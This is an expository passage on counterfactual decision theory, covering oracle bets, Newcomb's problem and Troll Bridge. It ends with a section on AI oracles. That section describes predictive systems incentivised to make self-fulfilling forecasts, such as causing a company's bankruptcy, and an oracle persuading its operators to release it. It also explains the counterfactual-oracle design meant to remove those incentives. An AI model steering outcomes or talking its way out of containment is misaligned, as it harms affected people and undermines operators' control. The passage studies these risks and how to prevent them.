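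Gelman and Mikhaeil propose keeping the asymmetric utility but treating each outcome as a matter of chance. They first average each outcome into a probability of survival and then apply the utility to the two probabilities, instead of computing the utility for each combination of life and death and then averaging. Since 6/7 is greater than 5/6, only the safer revolver now counts as saving a life, and it is therefore the recommended choice.

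Koch and colleagues argue that chance makes no difference. Expected counterfactual utility requires only a joint distribution over the outcomes, and there can be one whether the uncertainty is about the person or about a spin of the cylinder. The coin that someone might have tossed again with fresh chance factors was a case of this kind. The decision to average first changes the recommendation, and that step is ambiguous. If y is the outcome with the riskier revolver and z the outcome with the safer one, with 1 for survival and 0 for death, then "only the safer revolver spares you" can be written as z > y or as z × (1 − y). The two agree whenever y and z are 0 or 1. After averaging, y = 5/6 and z = 6/7, so the comparison is true and counts as 1, but the product is only 1/7. Using comparisons throughout favours the safer revolver, and using products favours the riskier one again.

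They also prove that, for two options and under mild conditions, averaging first leads to the same choices as using some utility that ignores counterfactual outcomes. So the proposal avoids the absurd result by dropping the asymmetry it was supposed to keep.

Another dispute concerns whether counterfactual utilities are coherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for rational preferences between gambles, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Koch and colleagues give an example of how such a circle can arise. Three treatments each lead to one of three equally likely health scores:

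- treatment A gives 2, 4 or 9;
- treatment B gives 1, 6 or 8;
- treatment C gives 3, 5 or 7.

If the results are independent, A does better than B in five of the nine combinations, B does better than C in five, and C does better than A in five. Someone who always wants the treatment more likely to beat its rival would exchange C for B, B for A, and then A for C again, and might pay a small fee each time.

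Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy all the axioms if the objects of preference include the outcomes of the options not taken. Choosing A over B is then a different object from choosing A over C, so the preferences no longer form a circle. The proof is sound, but relabelling the options does not protect this person from a trader who offers one exchange at a time. Evaluating all three treatments together with a single utility does give a consistent order, and Koch and colleagues consider this the natural approach for someone who must pick one of the three. However, the choice between A and B can then depend on what C would have done, even when C is not available.

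### Judging a decision afterwards

Looking back on a decision raises a different question from making one. Suppose the gambler has no oracle, abstains, and then sees that the bet would have won. If placing the bet could not have affected the result, the gambler would certainly have gained 10. Regret is understandable, but abstaining was still the right choice at a probability of 0.3, and someone who took the bet and won made a poor decision and was lucky.

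People may also anticipate regret when they choose. In experiments that Koch and colleagues discuss, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices, because the second pair of options divides the chances of winning in the first pair by four. A utility that also includes regret can explain them. Someone who takes the 80 per cent gamble and wins nothing knows that the other option would have paid. If the draws are independent, someone who takes the 20 per cent gamble and wins nothing would have had only a 25 per cent chance of winning with the other option. These experiments are evidence of how people choose, but they don't settle whether people ought to choose that way.

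Blame and legal liability often depend on what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a patient takes the doctor's original drug, fails to recover and sues. If the recovery rates are 0.5 with the drug and 0.3 without it, the probability that he would have recovered without it could be anything from 0 to 0.6. If the court's test is whether the drug more likely than not prevented his recovery, these rates are compatible with either verdict.

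In the example with men and women, the court could do better by considering the patient's sex and what he or she would have chosen. Among men who received the drug in the trial and did not recover, 21/51, or about 41 per cent, would have recovered without it. Among those who would have declined the drug if given the choice, the figure is 21/30, or 70 per cent. It is zero for men who would have chosen the drug and for all women. These patients all received the drug and did not recover, and they came from groups with the same recovery rates, but only the men who would have declined the drug have a strong case that it harmed them. That does not settle whether the doctor deserves blame, because if she had no way to learn a man's preference, giving him the drug offered the best chance of recovery.

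Dawid and Senn's argument about lost recoveries does not apply in the courtroom, because the verdict cannot change how this patient fared. Their doubt about the facts still applies, because if recovery depends partly on chance, even complete knowledge of the patient might give the court only a probability.

Liability can in turn affect how a hospital treats the next patient, because the hospital will take any damages it expects to pay into account. But damages are an ordinary outcome, which the hospital can forecast from past verdicts without knowing h. It needs h only if it wants to avoid harming patients whether or not it has to pay damages.

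## Choosing after an oracle has spoken about your choice

An oracle can also report on something that depends on the listener's decision, such as whether he will win his next bet. Before he chooses, the listener then has to work out what the report implies about the bet he doesn't place, which is a question about a counterfactual posterior.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, discusses a case in which the Yankees win 90 per cent of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, a bettor has to back one of the teams at these stakes:

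| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Without an oracle, betting on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and betting on the Red Sox has an expected value of −0.7.

Now suppose an oracle tells the bettor before each bet whether he will win it. If it says he will win, he gains 1 by backing the Yankees and 2 by backing the Red Sox. If it says he will lose, he loses 2 by backing the Yankees and only 1 by backing the Red Sox. The Red Sox look better in both cases, so evidential decision theory, which treats one's own act as evidence, recommends them every time. But a bettor who follows this advice loses nine bets in ten, with an average loss of 0.7 per game.

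Before the oracle speaks, the bettor would rather back the Yankees, but he knows that either report will change his mind. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He thinks that standard evidential decision theory breaks this rule and that standard causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, does not.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar mistake. A student deciding whether to study for an exam draws a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying looks better in both because it leaves more time for fun. The table misleads her because its columns should be independent of her choice, and studying makes her more likely to pass. "You win your bet" is a bad column heading for the same reason, since which team the bettor backs affects whether he wins. This remains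 true after the oracle has spoken, even though, as an evidential reasoner could reply, the probability of winning is then the same, 1 or 0, whichever team he backs.

The comparison therefore depends on whether the bettor keeps the oracle's report true or keeps the winning team the same when he imagines placing the other bet.

| Report | Bet placed | Winner | Result | Other bet, report still true | Other bet, same winner |
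|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | Yankees | Yankees | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| "You will win" | Red Sox | Red Sox | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| "You will lose" | Yankees | Red Sox | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| "You will lose" | Red Sox | Yankees | −1 | −2 | 1 |

If he holds fixed that the report is true, betting on the Red Sox is better by 1 in every row. If he instead holds fixed which team wins, the bet he places is the better one after "you will win" and the worse one after "you will lose."

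The guessing game had the same ambiguity. "You will win" means that the winner matches the bet, much as "coin XOR guess" recorded whether the coin and the guess differed. A bet has no effect on a baseball game, so it makes more sense to hold the winner fixed.

If the bettor is equally likely to place either bet, whichever team is going to win, the probability of a Yankees win is still 0.9 after either report, so backing the Yankees is still worth 0.7. In 1,000 games, he backs the Yankees 500 times and wins 450 of those bets, and he backs the Red Sox 500 times and wins 50. The oracle therefore says "you will win" before 500 games and "you will lose" before the other 500, and the Yankees win 450 games in each group. He learns only about his own bet from the report, since after "you will win" there is a 90 per cent chance that he will back the Yankees.

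### A prediction about one world

In the forum post *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, Leong reaches a similar view by asking what the oracle needs to know. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and the bettor would back them if told "you will win". The oracle can safely tell him that. It doesn't need to know what would happen if he backed the Red Sox, because it would not have made this prediction to someone who was going to back them. Leong concludes that the prediction has to be true only in the world that actually occurs.

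This means that the bettor's plan limits what the oracle can say. The table shows which reports would come true under each plan.

| Bettor's plan | If the Yankees are going to win | If the Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Always back the Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Always back the Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Yankees after "win", Red Sox after "lose" | Either | Neither |
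| Red Sox after "win", Yankees after "lose" | Neither | Either |

An oracle that never errs has to stay silent in the cells marked "neither". The table fits a general point Vladimir Nesov makes in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, that an agent's policy determines which versions of the agent exist as well as how they act. For example, someone who always backs the Yankees hears "you will lose" only before the one game in ten that the Red Sox win.

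Several readers of Leong's post disagreed with it. One objected that an oracle that says "you will win" to someone who then loses was never an oracle, so there is no need to restrict its predictions to particular worlds. Another imagined replacing the oracle with someone who promises to fix the game so that the bettor wins, or loses. He should then back the Red Sox, because his bet affects which team wins. This reply is probably the most useful, because it shows that the same words can support opposite bets depending on what causes them to be true.

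Nesov proposed that a prediction has to hold only in the world where the oracle delivers it, which may not be the actual world. Suppose the oracle charges an unavoidable fee of 100 after each prediction. The bettor's best plan is then to act so that any prediction he heard would be false. The oracle could not make a prediction, so he would never have to pay. His plan for how to respond to a prediction would affect what actually happens, even though he would never hear one.

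Nesov also defended keeping the report true in every option the bettor considers. The bettor doesn't yet know which bet he will place, so he can't tell which option the report is about. And when people imagine making a choice they won't make, they still assume that the laws of physics hold, although in a deterministic world those laws rule the choice out. Nesov suggested treating the oracle's accuracy the same way. This is consistent, but the bettor again bets on the Red Sox and loses 0.7 on average. Leong's principle removes the reason for keeping the report true, but it doesn't specify what to hold fixed instead. To decide that, the bettor needs to know that his bet doesn't affect the game.

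### Foreknowledge and causal decision theory

Leong thinks the argument damages causal decision theory too, because that theory also applies the oracle's prediction to every option. The version that Gallow defends in *Decision and foreknowledge* does not do this. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge that future events themselves cause, as if the oracle could see them. He argues that it creates no new problem for causal decision theory, although some philosophers have thought it does.

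In Gallow's version, the decision-maker conditions on everything they know, including the oracle's report. For each world that remains possible, they work out what an act would bring about, holding fixed everything the act does not affect. They then average the results using their current probabilities for those worlds.

This last requirement matters when an oracle says that a fair coin will land tails and someone offers a bet that gains $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. The bet does not affect the coin, so one should hold tails fixed, which makes betting a certain loss of $50. If one instead calculates the bet's value from the coin's 50 per cent chance of heads, the bet is worth $25 whatever the oracle says, and causal decision theory absurdly recommends it.

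In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle says that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. Gallow thinks you have no reason to prefer either gift, though it is tempting to choose your own, because Santa has already packed the gifts and the sticker doesn't change their contents. He suggests imagining that your sister is choosing, and that you can see what is in her gift. If you saw the toy there and she paid $90 to put the sticker on it, she would be wasting her money, because the toy was already hers. She would also be wasting it if you saw coal.

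Christopher Hitchcock's rule gives the opposite advice because it reverses the order of the steps. You start from your probabilities before the report, suppose that you perform the act, and only then condition on what the oracle said. In the sticker example, this makes it certain that whichever of you and your sister has the gift with the sticker has the toy. Applied to the baseball bets, the rule keeps the report true and recommends the Red Sox. In Gallow's order, you first use the report to estimate which team will win, then hold the winner fixed under either bet.

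Knowing what to hold fixed is harder when the act does affect the event in the report. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Gallow disagrees with the seemingly obvious answer, which is to avoid the black coin. If you flip the white coin, the report was about that coin and gives no information about how the black one would have landed. The black coin would then have had its usual two-thirds chance of heads, so flipping it would have been worth $30 on average. If you do flip the black coin, you lose $90.

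Let b be your probability of flipping the black coin. The expected value of flipping it is

30 × (1 − b) − 90 × b = 30 − 120b,

which is positive only when b is below a quarter. If you are fairly sure you will flip the white coin, the theory therefore tells you to flip the black one, and once you lean towards the black coin it tells you to flip the white one.

In a related case, a pauper can spend his life savings on armour before a battle. He has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with armour and a 10 per cent chance without it, and the oracle tells him that he will survive. If he buys the armour, it is probably the reason he survives, even though the prediction may seem to make it unnecessary. Suppose he values his life ten times as much as his savings. Under the theory, he should buy the armour if he thinks there is more than a one in five chance that he will buy it, and save his money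 if he thinks the chance is lower.

The baseball bets lead to both kinds of advice. After "you will win", the Yankees win if and only if the bettor backs them. If b is now his probability of backing them, the Yankees bet is worth 3b − 2 and the Red Sox bet 2 − 3b, so he should back the Yankees when b is above two-thirds. Whichever bet he settles on looks right. After "you will lose", the Yankees bet is worth 1 − 3b and the Red Sox bet 3b − 1, so he should back the Yankees when b is below one-third. Whichever bet he settles on now looks wrong. Leong reports that Carlsmith also finds that the oracle's prediction makes the bettor's decision unstable.

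Gallow accepts that giving advice of this kind is a flaw in causal decision theory, but says the theory already had this flaw. In an earlier problem, Death waits in either Aleppo or Damascus, depending on where he predicts you will go, and his predictions are extremely reliable. As you become surer that you will go to one city, the other looks safer. The theory is therefore unstable even when no one has foreknowledge, so Gallow's argument seems to succeed on its own terms. But it does little to help a bettor who has just heard "you will lose".

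Sometimes the right response is to doubt the oracle. Suppose you can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100. As you see yourself reaching for it, you should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what it said. In a case he takes from Reuben Stern, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells a would-be smoker that their lungs will blacken. Stern thinks they may as well smoke. Gallow adds that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. The oracle didn't say that the person's lungs will blacken whatever they do, and Gallow replies that if they smoke, they blacken lungs that would otherwise have stayed healthy.

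### Options that an observation has ruled out

The bettor can at least be unsure which bet he will place. A computer program that can predict its own behaviour may be certain of its next act. Its other acts then have probability zero, and it can't find their expected utilities by conditioning. This difficulty arises in an artificial environment that runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a hidden state, with all states equally likely.
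2. Chance decides whether there will be exploration, which means that the environment overrides the program and performs an act at random. This happens with a small probability ε.
3. The program receives a signal. Each combination of hidden state and exploration outcome has its own signal, but the program does not know which signals go with which states.
4. The program gives an expected utility for every act. Unless there is exploration, the environment performs the act with the highest figure.
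5. The payoff depends on the act and the hidden state.

The program also has an accurate prior over the signals, acts and payoffs, including its own behaviour. This is circular, because the prior depends on what the program does, which depends on the prior. The formal model handles this circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

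For example, suppose a delivery program has to choose between a north road and a south road. One of them is under water, and each is equally likely to be the dry one. Taking the dry road pays 10 and taking the wet one pays nothing. The environment forces the program to go north in 1 per cent of runs and south in another 1 per cent. This time the north road is under water and there is no exploration, so the program will go south. To work out what going north would pay, it does the following:

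1. It conditions on the signal.
2. It infers the hidden state, which is that the north road is under water.
3. It drops the signal but keeps the posterior on the hidden state, so it no longer assumes that there is no exploration.
4. It conditions on going north.

The last step works because exploration is independent of the hidden state. Even when the north road is flooded, the environment sends the program north 1 per cent of the time, so going north has a positive probability. Those runs have a utility of 0, so the program calculates an expected utility of 0 for north and 10 for south.

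The program can infer from its prior which signals come with exploration, but not which signals share a hidden state, so it has to choose how to match them. Each possible matching is a thin counterfactual. If the program matched today's signal with runs in which the south road was under water, it would conclude that going north would have yielded 10. It compares all the matchings and keeps the one with the highest expected utility under its prior.

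Two proofs show that this works. The first shows that, when there is no exploration, the program's estimate for the act it performs is within 4 × M × √ε of the true expected payoff with probability at least 1 − √ε, where M is the largest possible payoff. If M is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the estimate is within 0.4 of the truth at least 99 per cent of the time. The second shows that the program's average payoff is as high as the forced exploration allows. With the 2 per cent exploration rate of the delivery example, that average is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9. The program therefore chooses well, although the first proof doesn't cover its estimates for acts it doesn't perform.

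The method depends on exploratory acts having the same consequences as chosen ones. In the Troll Bridge problem they don't, because a troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses it as an exploration. The environment above can't represent this, since its payoffs depend only on the act and the hidden state. Adding the troll to the environment would make the program avoid crossing. One suggested solution, so far only a sketch, is to explore at every stage of a long reasoning process, so that if the troll punishes exploration at one stage, crossing at the previous stage still succeeds.

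Exploration also looks artificial when there is only one decision to make. A gambler choosing among slot machines has reason to try a machine that looks bad, because what he learns may help him later. In a single decision, exploration serves only to give every act a positive probability.

### Whether the two expectations should agree

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski raises a more practical worry, that forced exploration would eventually make an agent destroy the world if that were one of its available acts. Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect to learn enough to justify the experiment, and asks what should constrain their beliefs about the acts they don't perform.

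Demski argues that the expected utility of an act in a counterfactual should equal its expected utility given that the agent performs it, because otherwise a trader can make a Dutch book against the agent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money.

A simple version of this argument uses the baseball bets. The oracle has said "you will win", and the bettor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he will back the Yankees. A trader sells him a ticket that pays 1 if the Red Sox win. The ticket costs 0.95, and the trader promises to cancel the sale unless the bettor backs the Red Sox. The price looks good because, if he backs them after this report, they are certain to win. The trader then also offers to buy the ticket back for 0.20 if the bettor backs the Red Sox. When the bettor holds the winner fixed, he gives the Red Sox only a 10 per cent chance of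 winning, so he plans to sell. He therefore loses 0.75 if he backs the Red Sox and gains nothing if he backs the Yankees.

A causal decision theorist could reply that the bettor should reconsider the second offer once he has decided to back the Red Sox, because by then he will expect them to win. The trade works only if he chooses his bet and commits to selling at the same time. Accepting Demski's conclusion also brings back the loss of 0.7 per game, because a bettor who makes his counterfactual expectations match his conditional ones after the report backs the Red Sox every time.

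Demski's own worry about the conclusion comes from a logical version of Troll Bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and the agent's system of logic is inconsistent. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose my logic can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. I would then refuse to cross, unless my logic were inconsistent.
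3. So if I crossed anyway, my logic would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. So if my logic can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross, no matter how confident it initially was that its logic was sound. Demski considers this a real failure because the agent could have crossed.

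One way to block the argument is to require very little of counterfactuals. Demski describes a permissive theory whose only basic rule is that if the agent performs the act, what it said would happen must happen. Gallow imposes much the same requirement on his own theory. Under this rule, the agent can still expect 10 from crossing even if it supposes there is a proof that crossing is bad, so the second step of the argument fails. But Demski rejects the permissive theory because it allows the gaps that a trader can exploit.

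Demski would prefer the two expectations to agree in real situations without one being computed from the other. Suppose both put crossing at 10. When the agent supposes, as part of the argument, that it has a proof that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation falls but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, so the argument fails and there is no proof. Without a proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, and a trader has no difference to exploit. Demski has not yet built a theory that guarantees this agreement and is less than confident about the proposal.

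### Paying after the coin has landed

In the counterfactual mugging problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks you for the money.

Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. The predictor doesn't need to be very good. If she is right with probability a about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is the better plan whenever a is above 0.505. After you learn that the coin landed tails, though, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing.

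Both sides can agree on the counterfactual posterior. If the predictor is never wrong, you would certainly have received $10,000 on heads if you pay, and nothing if you refuse. The two sides disagree about whether the decision should still count the world in which the coin landed heads, now that its posterior probability is zero.

An agent using the delivery program's method would refuse. The method uses the prior to choose how to match its signals, but it evaluates acts after conditioning on the hidden state, which here would be tails. Demski says none of the theories above deals with this problem either.

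Some theories do recommend paying. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes Cohesive Decision Theory, which is roughly the view that you should follow the plan you would have committed to when your life began. At that point the coin could still have landed either way, so you would have wanted to commit to paying.

Someone who refuses can accept that they would have signed a binding agreement in advance, but point out that nobody offered them one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory in a similar way in other cases. They say that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only for people who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it.

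One side evaluates a plan, which is worth $4,950, and the other evaluates an act, which is worth −$100. The case for paying is strongest for someone who expects many such offers, because paying each time makes them richer in the long run. It is weaker for someone who faces a single offer and never had a chance to plan for it, because they would be giving up $100 for the sake of a world they know is not the actual one.

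### Newcomb's problem

In the original Newcomb's problem, which has no free look, the player takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to leave the clear box. Unlike the oracle in the baseball bets, the predictor doesn't announce her prediction, but her reliability still links that prediction to the player's choice.

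In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box hold the predictor's accuracy fixed when they imagine choosing differently, so the contents of the opaque box change with the choice. People who take both hold the contents fixed, so taking both always adds $1,000. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that these are two different games. In one, the predictor sets how her prediction depends on the choice, and the player sets how likely each choice is. In the other, the predictor sets how likely each prediction is, and the player's choice is independent of the prediction.

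The two games are incompatible even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time about each choice, and the player takes one box half the time. When she predicts one box, the player takes one box 90 per cent of the time, so the choice is not independent of the prediction. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the usual story doesn't specify which game the player is in, and that it doesn't matter whether the prediction is perfect. This explains why each side finds its own answer obvious, but a player in front of the boxes still has to decide which description is right.

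Isaacs and Levinstein express the disagreement as a difference in the probabilities the two theories use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the million is there given the act, while causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability that it is there, because the act cannot affect the contents. The theories disagree about the baseball bets in the same way, but a different theory makes people richer in each case. Bettors who follow evidential decision theory lose money on average, whereas people who follow it in Newcomb's problem usually leave with the million. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, distinguishes between doing well because of one's decisions and doing well because of one's opportunities. Someone who takes both boxes can say that the predictor gave them a worse opportunity. Wells accepts a defence of this kind and presents a new problem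 in which evidential decision theory leaves people poorer than causal decision theory does.

Hoang shows how much the evidential answer depends on what the predictor knows. In his version, the predictor uses her data to calculate the probability ω that the player will take one box. She then tosses a biased coin so that she fills the opaque box with probability ω. The player doesn't know ω but believes that the predictor shares their prior and has all of their data, and perhaps more data. If the player learned ω, they would therefore adopt it as their own probability of taking one box.

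Let p be the player's current probability of taking one box, which must equal the average of ω. Let σ² be the variance of ω, a measure of how far the player expects the predictor's extra data to move her away from p. Given ω, the player takes one box with probability ω and, independently, the opaque box is full with probability ω, so both happen with probability ω². The average of ω² is p² + σ². This gives the following posteriors:

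P(full | one box) = (p² + σ²)/p = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = (p − p² − σ²)/(1 − p) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The first exceeds the second by σ²/(p(1 − p)). If R is the prize in the opaque box and r the amount in the clear one, the player should take one box if and only if

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

With the usual prizes, r/R is 0.001. Suppose p is 1/2 and the player thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.68 if they take one box and 0.32 if they take both. The difference is worth $360,000, far more than the $1,000 in the clear box. But if the player thinks ω is either 0.51 or 0.49, the difference is worth only $400, and they should take both.

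If the predictor has the same data as the player, σ² is zero, and the player should take both boxes however large R is. If the extra data make the predictor almost certain of the choice, the right-hand side of the condition approaches 1, and the player should take one box as long as R is larger than r. Between these extremes, more data for the predictor can only raise σ², which favors taking one box.

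The result assumes that the player's data are a subset of the predictor's. If instead the player knows everything the predictor knows, they can work out ω themselves. They should then take both boxes, provided the coin toss is independent of their choice given what they know. Hoang expects the general pattern to hold when the player and predictor each have data the other lacks, or when their priors differ, but does not prove this.

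A causal decision theorist can accept this algebra and still take both boxes. Hoang defines a counterfactual expectation as an ordinary conditional expectation, so his formula measures how much the choice reveals about the contents of the opaque box. If the choice doesn't affect those contents, the relevant probability that the box is full is p for either choice, and taking both boxes is always better by r.

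Even someone who accepts Hoang's definition cannot always follow it successfully. Hoang imagines n closed boxes and a predictor who can calculate the player's own probability of choosing each one. The predictor puts the prize in the first box that the player has at most a 1/n chance of choosing, and at least one such box always exists. By the player's own reckoning, the chance of picking a box without the prize is therefore at least 1 − 1/n. With ten boxes, that is at least 90 per cent, even though the player can work out exactly where the prize is.

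## AI oracles asked what would happen if nobody read the answer

The oracle in the baseball example could not affect the game, because only the bettor heard its report. Other forecasts reach the people whose behaviour determines whether the forecasts come true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected AI system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. If investors lose confidence when they read the prediction, the company may go bankrupt because of it.

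### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the company has a 20 per cent chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. The system's developers train it to reduce the squared error of its forecasts, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the system announces 0.2 and the forecast changes nothing, the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If it announces 1 and the resulting panic makes failure certain, the error is 0. Training therefore favours the second forecast, although nobody meant to harm the company.

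Rubi and Johannes, in a forum post written for the SERI MATS research programme, make the same point about share prices. If everyone trusts the oracle, a forecast of a rise makes people buy and a forecast of a fall makes them sell, so either forecast can come true. They worry about very capable systems because ordinary life is hard to predict, and the most predictable futures may be ones in which humans are dead or no longer in control.

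The incentive exists only if developers score the system on outcomes that its answers could have influenced. If nobody ever read the answers, the incentive would disappear, but the oracle would be useless.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a compromise that they call a counterfactual oracle. Suppose the question is how much profit a company will make, and call that profit F. The procedure is as follows:

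1. The oracle gives its answer, o.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it said.
4. If the draw erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic grader keeps a copy, waits until the profit is known, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

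The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one such rule, because

E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²,

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. If o has no effect on F, the oracle can change only the last term, which is zero when o = E[F].

Since the oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, its expected reward is

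P(erased) × E[−(F − o)² | erased].

The first factor is constant, so the best answer is o = E[F | erased], the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast. For the company at risk of bankruptcy, announcing 1 now has an expected squared error of 0.8 in the scored cases, compared with 0.16 for announcing 0.2.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also worry that an oracle could talk its operators into releasing it. They assume the worst case, in which some answer would succeed. Under their design, the oracle earns nothing for giving that answer, because people read the answer only after the oracle's reward has been set to zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives* describes the system as unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

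The oracle can supply a full counterfactual posterior, not just an average. The operators can ask several questions at once and add up the scores, so they can ask for the probability of each possible profit. They can also ask for the most likely profit and its probability, but they need to choose the scoring rule carefully. Suppose the oracle names a profit that has probability p and truthfully reports p. If it is scored by minus the squared error, its expected score is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is close to 0 or 1, so it could do well by naming an almost impossible profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this with a family of scoring rules. One of them gives an expected score of p², which is highest for the most likely profit.

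### Why ordinary conditioning now works

Once someone has read an answer, the event that nobody reads it has probability zero, so conditioning on that event is undefined. The counterfactual oracle answers before the random draw that decides whether its answer is erased, when erasure still has a probability of, say, 1 per cent. Ordinary conditioning then gives P(F | erased) without a special rule for counterfactuals.

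The choice of which forecasts to erase also has to be random. If managers erased only the forecasts that embarrassed them, the erased cases would be mostly companies in trouble, and conditioning on erasure would reflect those companies' troubles more than the effect of nobody reading the forecast. With random erasure, erased and published cases differ on average only in whether anyone read the answer, as in a randomised trial. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a twin network, a type of diagram introduced by Balke and Pearl that contains two copies of the same world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, where nobody does.

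Erasure, like the engineer's records of yes-rates, can't answer some questions about individual cases. Suppose the oracle publishes a gloomy forecast, the company fails, and its shareholders ask whether it would have survived if nobody had read the forecast. Erasure can show only how often similar companies fail when nobody reads the forecast.

### What erasure costs

At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 questions yield about 10 scored cases. If the true failure rate were 20 per cent, an estimate from those cases alone would typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Raising the erasure rate to 10 per cent gives about 100 scored cases and reduces the typical error to 4 points, but users lose about 100 answers. Rubi and Johannes list among the drawbacks of this training that it is expensive, slow and discards information. Developers also have to wait a year to score an answer about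 next year's profits.

The grader must be able to check the answer without help from anyone who has seen it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question is useful only if someone still tests the treatment after the answer is erased. Otherwise the grader has nothing to compare the answer with, and poor grading of unread answers will make the answers people read unreliable too.

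### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies' profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast is public, each company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, because investors and customers react to what they read. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It predicts a company's profit from the company's identity, and learns only from cases where the forecast was erased before anyone read it.

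The network's error on erased answers fell to zero. Its error on published answers did not, as the formula makes clear for a network that has learned the unread profits perfectly:

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Oracle's answer | Profit once the answer is public | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 |

If users ask about every company equally often, the average squared error on published answers is about 19. More training would not reduce it, because the network already gives the right answer to the question it learned to answer. A user who took that answer as a forecast of the actual profit would underestimate the profit by nearly a quarter.

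Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes that the warnings will prevent them. A good warning describes the danger if nobody acts on it, so it isn't faulty just because the danger never arrives. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the unread case is the wrong one for a founder who wants to know how her company will do after investors have seen the forecast.

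The experiment shows that the two questions can have different answers and that a network can learn to answer the one about what would happen if nobody read its answer. It does not test safety, because a network that turns 26 inputs into a number cannot plan to deceive anyone. Its good behaviour is therefore little evidence of how a system that could do so would behave.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training examples

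Erasing answers closely resembles ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, developers compare a system's output with a known correct answer, called a label, and adjust the system to reduce the difference. Online learning continues these adjustments while the system is in use. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that erasing an answer means selecting that question as a training example. The eventual outcome is the label, and publishing an answer is normal use of the system.

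Two conditions are stricter than usual. The label must be produced without influence from the system's output, so the output has to stay hidden until the label exists. The selection must also be random and happen only after the system has answered.

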